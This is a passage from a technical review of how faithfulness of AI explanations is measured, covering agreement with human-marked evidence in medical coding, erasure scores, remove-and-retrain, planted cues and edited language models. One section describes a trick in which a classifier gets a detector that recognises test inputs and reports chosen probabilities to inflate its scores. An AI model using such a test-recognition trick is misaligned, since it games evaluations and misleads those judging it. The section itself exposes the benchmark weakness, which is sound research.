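On CoS-E, the dataset of common-sense questions, random scores got 0.594, even though only about 27% of tokens are marked. Short texts raise the figure somewhat, because a marked token ranked first by luck has a large effect on the average. But a typical CoS-E text has 28 tokens with seven or eight marked, and random rankings of such a text should have an average precision of about 0.35. The reason for the remaining difference is unclear.

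The raw numbers are misleading because they don't account for how well random scores do on each dataset. Attention weights got a higher AUPRC on CoS-E (0.606) than on Evidence Inference (0.506), but on CoS-E they barely beat random scores, and two other attribution methods did worse than random. Correcting for chance as kappa does, with the random score as the chance level, gives attention weights 0.03 on CoS-E and 0.50 on Evidence Inference.

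Token F1 has a similar problem, because selecting every token gives perfect recall and a precision equal to the share of tokens that humans marked. On CoS-E, this gives an F1 of roughly 0.4, higher than the 0.331 that one of the trained models tested by DeYoung and colleagues got there. The realistic maximum also varies between datasets. On BoolQ, individual annotators averaged an F1 of 0.617 against the majority vote of their own group, so a system that scores 0.6 is about as close to the reference answer as a person is.

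### Giving credit for repeated mentions

None of these choices helps system D, whose selection is correct but in an unmarked place. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report position-independent scores, which compare the words themselves and ignore where they occur. Here is how one model did on the same hospital discharge summaries:

| What has to match | Position matters | Position ignored |
|---|---|---|
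| Tokens (F1) | 43.0 | 56.8 |
| Exact spans (F1) | 27.8 | 39.2 |

The four extraction methods that Cheng and colleagues built on this type of model differ by less than seven points in token F1, but a single method's score varies by 29 points across the cells of the table.

Most of the token-level gain comes from precision, which rises from 40.5 to 65.3, while recall rises only from 46.3 to 50.7. We would expect this if the model often highlights second mentions that the coders skipped. In support of this explanation, ignoring position adds about 15 points to token F1 on records where coders marked just enough evidence to justify each code, but only about five on records where they tried to mark all the evidence.

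The drawback of a position-independent score is that it gives credit for a matching string even when the string means something different. Cheng and colleagues give the example of "hr", which can stand for "heart rate" or "hour".

### Match categories

Beckh and colleagues argue that F1 and IOU are suitable for benchmarking but don't tell a coder much about how close a highlight is to the right place. Often it's enough to draw the coder's attention to the right few lines. They sort each case into one of five categories:

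- **Empty:** no token scores above the cut-off, so there is no highlight.
- **Exact match:** the selected and marked tokens are the same.
- **Proximate match:** the highlight includes at least one token from every marked span, and any other selected tokens lie within a window of ten tokens.
- **Partial match:** there is some overlap, but the highlight misses a marked span entirely or includes a token outside the window.
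- **No match:** the highlight and the marked spans have no tokens in common.

Systems A, B and C are all proximate matches, and D is no match. A system that selected both A's and D's text would get only a partial match, because the second mention is too far away. So the categories allow loose boundaries but still penalize correct text that the coder didn't mark.

Beckh and colleagues applied them to two models, one trained with the coders' marks and one without. The model trained with the marks found at least one correct token in about 80% of cases, but exact matches were much rarer. Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, then read all the cases with no match. They judged that the highlight agreed in meaning with the marked text in 46% of these cases for the model trained with the marks and 53% for the model trained without them.

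If those judgements are right, the first model pointed to suitable wording in almost nine in ten cases. That figure is probably too high. The researchers were strict about wording, and accepted pairs such as "obesity" and "obese", but they compared only the strings, not the surrounding text. "Hypertension" in a sentence about the patient's mother would count as a match for "hypertension" in the patient's own diagnosis. Beckh and colleagues acknowledge that a more precise analysis would need experts.

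### Letting a language model decide what matches

A more recent coding system shows how much the answer can depend on the measure. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *From Documents to Spans*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on about 200,000 short pieces of evidence paired with codes, and on 248 full documents with evidence annotations. The model writes out the evidence it has found and then the code. They compared it on MDACE with a version trained on the documents alone:

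| Measure (%) | Documents only | Documents and short spans |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence appears verbatim in the note | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| Evidence overlaps a marked span at all | 67.1 | 74.5 |
| Evidence has an IOU above 0.5 with a marked span | 47.0 | 54.2 |
| Recall, as matched by GPT-5.1 | 64.6 | 73.9 |
| F1, as matched by GPT-5.1 | 67.4 | 71.9 |

The top row, which Zhang and colleagues call the "Exact Match Rate", measures how often the model copied its evidence verbatim from the note, not whether that evidence matches the coders' marks. A system that copied random sentences would get 100%. Most of the model's failures here are small rewrites, such as "Macrosytosis" for "Macrocytosis", or "ventricular fibrillation" where the note has "vfib".

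The overlap rows do measure agreement with the coders. About a fifth of the evidence touches a marked span but doesn't pass the 0.5 threshold. With spans this short, many of those cases could be differences of a word or two. The remaining quarter of the evidence touches no marked span, and it could include second mentions like D's. Neither figure separates harmless differences from mistakes.

To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the list of predicted spans with the list of marked spans. They told it to merge duplicates within each list, ignore minor differences in wording, and accept a predicted span that is more specific than the marked one. They also told it to reject contradictions, such as "left" against "right", and to match each span at most once. System D would get full credit under these rules, as would a system that wrote "hypertension" where the coder marked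 "HTN".

The reported recall and F1 imply that precision stayed at about 70% when the researchers added the short spans to the training data. The whole improvement on this measure came from recall, because the extra training helped the model find more of the marked evidence.

Matching by meaning is a sensible remedy for the faults of token overlap, but it adds a new source of error. GPT-5.1 receives the two lists but not the note, so it can't check whether a phrase was negated or referred to a relative. It is also instructed to find the pairing that produces the most matches, which makes it more likely to count doubtful cases as matches. Accepting more specific wording is especially risky in medical coding, because an added detail can change which code applies. Zhang and colleagues report that people agreed with a language model's judgements about 97% of the time, but those judgements concerned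 the quality of the training spans, so this agreement doesn't show that the matching is accurate.

In Huang and Lane's benchmark, GPT-5-mini at least partly overlapped 74.9% of the marked spans and completely missed the other 2,524. They used GPT-5.4 to sort the misses, and it classified 64% as mistakes by the human annotators. If that is correct, about 16% of all the marked spans are wrong. But no expert checked the classification, and a model from the same family as the detector might make the same errors and so wrongly count the detector's misses as annotator mistakes. Huang and Lane describe the proportions as approximate.

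Coders could guard against matching errors with little effort by checking a sample of the matcher's decisions against the note, including pairs it rejected. Researchers could then report the matcher's error rate next to the ordinary overlap scores.

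## The case for testing explanations only against the model

Even a perfect matcher would establish only that a highlight agrees with the coder. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody should measure faithfulness by such agreement or by any other human opinion of an explanation.

### Why people can't annotate the reason

To say whether a classifier relied on the word "lisinopril", an annotator would have to know how the classifier reached its output, and anyone who knew that wouldn't need an explanation. Writing down the correct explanation in advance requires the same knowledge, so hiring better annotators doesn't help. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) made the same point about image classifiers.

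Annotators mark what they would use to do the task themselves. Scoring against their marks therefore brings in beliefs about what the model *should* do, and models often do something else. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a model on multiple-choice reading questions and then blanked out the questions, leaving only the passages and the answer options. The model gave the same answer in 64.0% of cases, whereas random guessing among the four options would have matched about 25% of the time. In most of the unchanged cases, the model's confidence fell by less than 0.1. Any sensible annotator would treat the question as essential, but for many of these answers a faithful explanation would give it little weight.

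Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, produced a more extreme mismatch with a linear classifier for handwritten digits. Such a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so each pixel's exact contribution is known. At first, the pixel that contributed most always lay inside a box drawn around the digit. Wang and Wang then changed the weights of the top left pixel so that it contributed most to every digit's score. Agreement with the boxes fell from 100% to 0%, but accuracy stayed at 79.51% and the explanation was exactly right both times. The example is a little artificial, because a pixel that raises all ten scores equally can't affect which digit the model predicts.

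Human labels also don't help test explanations of the model's mistakes. When the model assigns a wrong code, coders have marked no evidence for it, but something in the note still raised its probability. Jacovi and Goldberg want a test that works in this case too.

Advocates of this approach apply the same standard to models whose designers call them interpretable by construction. DeYoung and colleagues exempt from their faithfulness tests models in which one part selects text and another classifies using only that selection, reasoning that the classifier must have used the selection. That is true of the classifier, but it doesn't explain how the first part chose the text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a selector that passes on a period if a review is positive and a comma if it is negative. The classifier relies only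 on the punctuation mark, but the mark doesn't show a reader why the model judged the review positive or negative.

I think the argument about annotation succeeds, but it shows only that people can't learn a model's reasons by reading the text. Researchers can still know those reasons by choosing a model simple enough to read, as Wang and Wang did, or by planting a reason themselves.

### What the tests assume

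Without labels, researchers test for properties they think a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to three assumptions, which they present as the field's working definitions without necessarily endorsing them.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If this is true, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be wrong about at least one of them. The assumption also justifies checking an explanation that is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, by how often its outputs match the original's. But it is doubtful that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, since two programs can sort every list identically using different procedures.

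The prediction assumption is that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers use it to reject methods whose highlights change a lot when a synonym replaces a word in the input. Ju and colleagues reply that the model's reasoning may have changed too. A two-label classifier would repeat its prediction half the time even if its reasoning were random, so an unchanged prediction is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning.

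The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Erasure tests, which remove or isolate the selected text and measure how the model's output changes, depend on this assumption.

Researchers mostly use these assumptions to show that a method is not faithful, by finding a case where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because an explanation simplifies the model, so some input will always expose a difference. They call instead for degrees of faithfulness, either for particular models and tasks or for particular kinds of input. For instance, a hospital might learn that a method is reliable on short discharge summaries but not on long ones. They left it to the field to define these degrees formally.

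### Deleting text and measuring the change

The best-known erasure scores are the two in DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark. Write *p(x)* for the probability that the model gives its predicted label on the full text *x*. Write *p(x∖r)* for its probability for the same label without the rationale *r*, and *p(r)* for its probability with only the rationale. Then

*comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)*

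*sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)*

A high comprehensiveness score means that the model's confidence in its label falls sharply when the rationale is removed. A low sufficiency score means that the rationale alone keeps that confidence close to its level on the full text. Suppose a model gives its label a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.60 without the rationale and 0.85 with the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.30 and sufficiency is 0.05. The rationale is almost enough by itself, but the model still favors the same label without it, so the remaining text must also contribute to the prediction.

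These scores can separate cases that a coder's marks can't, without anyone having to decide which word ought to matter. For the classifier that relied on "lisinopril", the comprehensiveness of "HTN" is only 0.94 − 0.93 = 0.01, while that of "lisinopril" is 0.94 − 0.12 = 0.82.

When an attribution method ranks all the tokens, DeYoung and colleagues average over several cut-offs. They remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn:

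*average comprehensiveness = (1/6) × Σ [p(x) − p(x∖r_k)], for k = 0 to 5*

Here *r_1* to *r_5* are the five selections and *r_0* is empty. If the probability falls by 0.02, 0.08, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60 for the five selections, the average is 0.20, counting the zero fall for *r_0*. Average sufficiency is calculated the same way, except that the model receives only the selected tokens.

None of these numbers means much without a comparison. Removing either half of a text will probably hurt a classifier's predictions, and some classifiers are more sensitive to this than others. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also score ten random rankings of the tokens and average the results. On e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, the attribution method LIME had an average sufficiency of 0.389, which was better than the 0.487 for random rankings, though it looks poor on its own. Attention weights got 0.583,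 worse than random.

Human annotation still affects one version of this test, because DeYoung and colleagues set the size of a single selection from the average length of the human marks. Exhaustive annotation more than doubled the marked share of the movie reviews. A cut-off based on those marks would make the test remove more than twice as much text, and every method's score could change even though the model hadn't. The effect is fairly mild because the marks determine how many tokens to remove but not which ones. The averaged version avoids it by using fixed percentages.

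Beliefs about the task can also determine which parts of the input a test never removes. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) never remove the question from datasets such as BoolQ and MultiRC, because it normally determines how a model should read the document. But a model like the one Ju and colleagues tested might largely ignore the question, and a test that always keeps the question couldn't reveal that.

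### When either of two cues is enough

Imagine a third classifier that gives I10 a probability of 0.90 if the note contains "HTN" or "lisinopril", and 0.05 if it contains neither. On a note with both words, deleting only one of them leaves the probability at 0.90. Each word therefore gets a comprehensiveness of 0, the same as "osteoarthritis", which the classifier ignores.

Sufficiency helps here because "HTN" alone keeps the probability at 0.90, for a perfect score of 0, while "osteoarthritis" alone lowers it to 0.05. For this reason, *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations across languages, recommends reading sufficiency and comprehensiveness together. If sufficiency improves while comprehensiveness falls, the cited text alone is enough for the label, but the model could also have reached it from other cues.

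Highlighting both words gives a comprehensiveness of 0.85 and a sufficiency of 0. A classifier that needs *both* words would get the same scores for the same highlight, so neither the highlight nor the scores can show that either word alone was enough.

Giving each word a number doesn't solve this. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Normalized AOPC* that one existing test cannot be satisfied in such cases. Each word's number has to equal the effect of removing that word alone, which is 0 for both, yet the two numbers have to add up to the effect of removing both, which is 0.85 here. Explaining the output by pairs of words is more promising. Sun runs erasure tests on explanations made of single tokens, token pairs and span pairs, and masks the same number of tokens for each type so that none gains from removing more text.

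Edin and colleagues also show that the best possible score depends on the model. One of their toy models has four inputs. Either of the first two is enough to produce 0.7 of the output, and either of the other two is enough to produce 0.3. They remove the inputs one at a time and average the total drop in output after each removal. The best possible order produces drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, for an average of 0.6. If the model instead needs both inputs in each pair, the best average is 0.925. A perfect ranking for one model can therefore score below a mediocre ranking for another.

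Trained models differ in the same way. On short Yelp reviews, the best achievable comprehensiveness averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that had compared such scores across models. Their remedy is to rescale:

*normalized score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)*

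Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removing the tokens, and a 12-token text has 479 million possible orders. An approximate search took about a minute for a 100-token text and ten minutes for 512 tokens, though models trained on one news dataset needed a much wider search.

Normalization often changed which model seemed to have the more faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the order of attribution methods within one model. On the news dataset, the rank correlation between original and normalized comprehensiveness was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Normalization therefore matters less when comparing methods on a single classifier. It can't correct a problem with removing tokens, because its limits also come from removing them.

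### Unfamiliar inputs

A classifier learns from complete documents, but an erasure test gives it documents with text removed. Its confidence may fall because it relied on the removed text, or because the altered documents are unlike those it was trained on.

Hooker and colleagues measured this effect in a standard image classifier with an accuracy of 76.68%. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with a constant color, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But the same type of model reached 63.53% when it was trained on images altered in this way. The remaining pixels still contained most of the useful information, so the original classifier failed mainly because the altered images were unfamiliar to it.

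This can make a useless explanation look good. Wang and Wang found that masking random pixels initially lowered an image classifier's score faster than masking those ranked highest by Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method for images, even though a random ranking contains no information about the classifier. The isolated dots produced by random masking seem to disrupt the classifier more than the solid patches Grad-CAM picks out. For a similar reason, deleting scattered words from a sentence might do more damage than deleting a phrase.

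Hase and colleagues argue that when part of an input is replaced, the size of the fall in the model's confidence depends on things the model never learned. They object to the usual framing of the problem, in which the cause of the fall is unclear, because for one particular trained model the cause is clearly the replacement. Their example is a classifier trained on single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in training, so the classifier's response to it depends largely on its random starting values and its designers' choices. People who see words highlighted as an explanation expect the highlighting to reflect what the model learned from data.

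### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Hsia and colleagues devised a way to exploit this weakness. They added a detector to an existing classifier and trained it to recognize whether an input was an original text, a rationale alone, or a text with its rationale removed. Original texts go to the classifier as usual, so the predictions and highlights on them stay essentially the same. The system reports a probability of 0 for the predicted label when the rationale has been removed, and 1 when the input is the rationale alone.

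In the worked case above, where the full text has a probability of 0.90, a perfect detector would raise comprehensiveness from 0.30 to 0.90 and improve sufficiency from 0.05 to −0.10. (Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so higher is better in their results.)

On Evidence Inference, the dataset of clinical trial reports, the trick raised comprehensiveness for attention weights from 0.13 to 0.61, while the task F1 score stayed at 58.2. The paper reports identical attention scores for the fact-checking dataset FEVER, so one of the two sets may be a copying error. The result also holds on movie reviews, where comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, again with no change in task performance. Even random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65 on the reviews, above the 0.38 that LIME, the best real method, scored without the trick.

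This trick shows that a score can depend almost entirely on how a model treats texts that no user will ever submit. It isn't evidence that published scores are inflated, because no ordinary classifier contains a detector for test inputs. Researchers can avoid the trick by comparing several methods on one classifier that nobody has tuned for the test. The risk is much greater on a leaderboard where people submit the classifier and the explanations together.

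### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues address the problem of unfamiliar inputs with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They use an attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replace the top-ranked ones, train a new model from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on altered images, a large fall in accuracy suggests that the replaced pixels were informative.

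They checked this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the useless features first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until only the four informative features remained. On real images, several popular attribution methods did no better under ROAR than a random ranking.

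The drawback is that ROAR tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose most notes that mention "lisinopril", the word our classifier relied on, also say "HTN". Deleting the drug name everywhere and retraining would produce a classifier that relies on "HTN" and is about as accurate. ROAR would then score a correct explanation as if it had picked out an unimportant word. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can keep accuracy from falling, so they measure it at several levels of removal. That helps only if the ranking puts all the redundant features near the top, and a faithful ranking for the original classifier wouldn't put "HTN" there.

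Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another fault in ROAR by blurring the attribution scores before running the test. Blurring uses only the scores, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons in the 2026 version of their experiments. ROAR seems to favor solid patches, whatever the model relied on. On bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left the retrained model with 71% accuracy, while removing one random block of the same size left it with 28%. Wang and Wang found the opposite bias without retraining, so retraining removes one effect of the shape of the gaps and introduces another. These results are all for images, and text may behave differently.

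### Training the model for the test

Another approach keeps the model that researchers want to explain but trains it to handle missing text. In 2021, Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text, with the same label but with 50% to 95% of its removable tokens randomly deleted. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with random gaps by up to 22.9 points.

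The erasure scores changed a lot. On BoolQ, Hase and colleagues tried many random selections for each text and kept the one with the best score. Comprehensiveness was 0.56 for ordinary models and 0.32 for the specially trained ones. The two kinds of model may also rely on different words, but much of the higher score probably came from unfamiliar inputs, so it isn't a good reason to prefer the ordinary model.

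The same random search had better sufficiency than LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons. If an erasure score measures faithfulness well, searching directly for the selection with the best score is a good way to explain a model. Hase and colleagues accept this for models trained on texts with gaps. For other models, such a search may only find the words whose absence disrupts the model most.

Later work reduced the computation needed for this preparation, then moved it to the start of training. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes masking tokens while adapting a general-purpose language model to a task, with no loss of performance on 16 datasets. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues mask tokens throughout the training of Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. It is trained to fill in masked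 tokens in texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked, so a missing token is a normal input. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness by two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the explanation correctly predicts, within some tolerance, the effect of changing the input. Validity means that the model's training covered changes of that kind. Training with masks meets the validity condition, at least for random masks. But an erasure test removes the words that matter most, which random masking will rarely do in a long text, so the test inputs could still differ somewhat from those seen in training.

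Steerling-8B scores an input token by the change in the output when a mask replaces that token, so its explanations automatically agree with the model when one token is masked at a time. Agreement is harder when several tokens are masked together. If "HTN" and "lisinopril" are each enough to produce the output, both score 0, and the explanation wrongly predicts that masking both will change nothing. The model's familiarity with masks doesn't prevent this error.

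The repair also applies only to models trained for it. A hospital that wants to check its existing classifier would have to retrain it first, and the retrained classifier might rely on different words.

### What a removal can establish

Ju and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that an erasure test is itself an attribution method. When the selection is a single token, comprehensiveness becomes the "leave-one-out" method, which scores each token by the effect of deleting it. The test then measures how well one attribution method agrees with another. When Ju and colleagues deleted words, leave-one-out scored best of three methods. When they replaced words with likely alternatives, a method that also uses likely alternatives scored best. They could make the third method score best too, by blanking out the unimportant words as that method does.

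Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions. Someone always has to decide what it means for a word to be absent, and Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report that decision with the result.

That seems a reasonable reply to the charge of circularity. "Deleting 'lisinopril' lowers this classifier's probability for I10 from 0.94 to 0.12" is a precise claim about the model, and anyone with access to the model can check it without a coder's help. Replacing the word with another drug name tests a different claim, so a different result would not contradict the first. Saying that "lisinopril" was the classifier's *reason* goes further than either claim. To measure how often an erasure test identifies the reason correctly, researchers need models whose reasons they already know.

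## The case for building models whose reasons are known

Researchers can know one of a model's reasons if they choose it in advance. They plant a cue that determines the label in the training data, verify that the trained model uses it, and then check whether an explanation identifies it. The cue can serve as ground truth because they chose it before running any attribution method.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its attribution method would expose a classifier that relies on the wrong words. Its engineers could take old notes, assign I10 to about half of them at random, and add an invented ward code, "W9", to those notes only. A classifier trained on these notes can't learn anything about I10 from "HTN" or "lisinopril", because neither word is now correlated with I10. If it assigns I10 correctly on new notes prepared in the same way, it must be using "W9". An attribution method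 that highlights "HTN" would then be wrong, even if the highlight looks sensible to a coder.

Such a check is useful because attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey describe an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a film-review classifier. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in a sentence, and two others gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the classifier's output depended on who was in the film wouldn't know what to conclude from these scores.

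### Planting words in the training data

Bastings and colleagues turned the idea into a step-by-step protocol for text. They used three datasets: single sentences from film reviews, full-length film reviews, and Wikipedia comments with labels for toxicity. They copied some of the texts, inserted made-up tokens at random places, and relabeled the copies to follow a rule. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. They tried three rules:

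- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another made-up token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** "#0" and "#1" are both present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

They trained two types of classifier on the enlarged datasets, BERT (a language model already trained on a large body of general text) and an LSTM (an older kind of network that processes text word by word). To check that the classifiers had learned the rules, they tested them on texts that all contained the cue, and accuracy was at least 99.7% in every case. Classifiers trained only on the original data got 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label.

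Each attribution method then ranked the tokens. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that are planted ones, counting the top token for the single-token rule and the top two for the others. Besides LIME, they tested three classes of method based on the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to the numbers that represent a token. The first uses the slope alone, "gradient times input" multiplies it by the numbers themselves, and Integrated Gradients averages it over a series of inputs between a blank text and the real one. Here are the precision scores for one version of each on the full-length film reviews:

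| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

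The plain gradient was the best method for BERT on both two-token rules, but the worst for the LSTM on ordered pairs. All four methods found the single token perfectly in the LSTM, so testing only that rule would have shown no difference between them.

Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. A token's gradient is a vector of numbers, which researchers have to reduce to one score. The table uses the vector's length, which ignores the signs of the numbers. Averaging the numbers instead cut BERT's precision on the single-token rule from 0.99 to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative values cancel out.

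The verification is weaker for the token-in-context rule. Every text in the cue-only test set contained all the tokens the rule needs, so a classifier that looked only for "#0" or "#1" would also have scored 100%. To discourage this, Bastings and colleagues added stray cue tokens to some ordinary training texts without changing their labels, but neither of their accuracy checks would show whether it worked. For the LSTM, the plain gradient's precision of 0.50 means it typically found one of the two tokens. The method may have failed, or it may have correctly described a classifier that used only one of them.

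### Making sure the cue is the only reason

A planted cue isn't ground truth if the model can predict the label accurately without it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in earlier work on images. One team had paired photographs of dogs and birds with backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and had argued that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was highly accurate when given only the animal, only the background, or both, so an explanation that highlighted the animal might have been correct.

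Their solution is the coin toss from the hospital example. They keep each label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, then add the cue according to the new labels. For two labels, the expected accuracy of a classifier that doesn't use the cue is at most

*max(r, 1 − r)*

which is 0.5 when *r* is 0.5. A classifier with 97% accuracy on a large test set must then be using the cue.

One experiment gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The classifier was more than 97% accurate, but articles received only 8.6% of its attention weight, barely above their 7.9% share of the words. The average over 11 training runs was 10.3%. This classifier mixes information from neighboring words into each word's representation before it applies attention, so a high weight on "beer" might partly reflect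 the "the" in front of it. Even then, a reader who saw "beer" highlighted would wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on that word.

Zhou and colleagues also tested models in which one part selects words and another classifies using only the selection. Most of these selected the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of each review correlated with the label, some models also selected articles from the other half. The classifying part does not have to use every word it receives.

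The results for images were mixed too. Zhou and colleagues altered bird photographs in ways that gave away a random label, such as adding a watermark or a blur. SHAP, the best of five attribution methods, put an average of 69% of its attribution on the altered region when that region covered 40% of the image. The methods often did better at finding a watermark than at showing that its absence had led to a negative prediction. Absence is even harder to show with highlights on text. If the hospital's classifier withholds I10 because a note doesn't contain "W9", there is no word to highlight.

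### Two edits that give the same answer

Language models often explain their answers in sentences, which makes it harder to produce an explanation that is definitely wrong. Random words don't form an explanation, so they can't serve as a bad example the way random scores can for highlights. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, solve this by editing the information stored in a model in two different ways that lead to the same answer.

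Zaman and Srivastava edit one copy of a model to encode that Rihanna is a researcher, and another to encode that she is a lawyer. When asked "Is Rihanna a singer?", both copies should answer "No". The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful only to the first copy, and the explanation that she is a lawyer is faithful only to the second. Zaman and Srivastava then give both explanations to a faithfulness measure, along with the first copy. A good measure should score the researcher explanation higher. Human judgement doesn't help here, because a person who knows who Rihanna is would reject both explanations.

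Diagnosticity is how often a measure gets such pairs right:

*diagnosticity = (1/N) × Σ 1[F(u) > F(v)]*

Here *N* is the number of pairs, *u* is the faithful explanation in a pair, *v* is the unfaithful one, and *F* is the measure's score. The bracketed term is 1 when the faithful explanation scores higher and 0 otherwise. Random guessing would give a diagnosticity of about 0.5.

In the main experiments, the "edit" is a new fact at the start of the prompt, with an instruction to use it. Besides fact-checking, the models complete analogies between cities and countries, count the objects of a given type in a list, and answer questions that take several steps of reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion).

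Four of the measures alter the explanation and record how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. Early Answering cuts the explanation short, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, Adding Mistakes changes a word so that it no longer makes sense, and Paraphrasing rewords it. A large change in confidence counts as a sign of faithfulness, except for Paraphrasing, where a small change does. CC-SHAP compares the parts of the input that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps a second model predict the answer. Counterfactual Edits inserts a random word into the question and marks the explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word.

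The table shows diagnosticity for Qwen, then Gemma. The CC-SHAP row is for explanations that come before the answer.

| Measure | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0.561, 0.563 | 0.561, 0.509 | 0.609, 0.581 | 0.510, 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559, 0.598 | 0.318, 0.939 | 0.539, 0.506 | 0.490, 0.540 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.493, 0.405 | 0.580, 0.599 | 0.579, 0.417 | 0.440, 0.550 |
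| Filler Tokens | 0.824, 0.280 | 0.554, 0.551 | 0.432, 0.266 | 0.515, 0.470 |
| Early Answering | 0.752, 0.416 | 0.501, 0.300 | 0.468, 0.286 | 0.490, 0.465 |
| Simulatability | 0.013, 0.077 | 0.008, 0.007 | 0.011, 0.011 | 0.005, 0.020 |
| Counterfactual Edits | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 |

No measure did significantly better than 0.5 on every task and model. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases and significantly so in five, but its best score was only 0.609. Filler Tokens did very well on fact-checking with Qwen, but with Gemma it scored the wrong explanation higher most of the time, possibly because the planted fact stays in the prompt throughout the test. Replacing a correct explanation with dots removes only a repetition of that fact, so the answer may barely change.

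### Ties and failed edits

The scores near zero are not as bad as they look, because the formula counts ties as failures. The faithful explanation must score strictly higher, but a measure whose only outputs are "faithful" and "unfaithful" will often give both explanations the same label. If it chose each label by coin toss, its diagnosticity would be only 0.25, because it succeeds only when it labels the faithful explanation "faithful" and the other "unfaithful." So 0.5 is the wrong baseline for such measures unless each tie counts as half a success.

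Zaman and Srivastava also compared yes-or-no and continuous versions of the same measures. On fact-checking with Qwen, switching to the continuous version raised Filler Tokens from 0.008 to 0.824 and Paraphrasing from 0.278 to 0.561. They conclude that continuous measures are more diagnostic. The increases are partly due to how they count ties, but a measure that nearly always gives two explanations the same score is of little use for choosing between them.

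The edits are a bigger problem, because the test assumes that each edited model relies on the planted fact. Zaman and Srivastava checked this with perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. An edited model should have lower perplexity on the explanation that matches its edit than on the other one. This held for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs.

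In the analogy task, the model names the country that completes a prompt such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to". In one copy of the model, Paris is still the capital of France, while in the other it is only a city. Both copies should answer France. But Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the edits conflict with facts the models have learned very well, and a model unaffected by the edit would also answer France. CC-SHAP's scores of 0.318 and 0.939 on this task are therefore weak evidence. They may even reflect a preference for one wording, since the competing explanations always contrast "capital" with "city".

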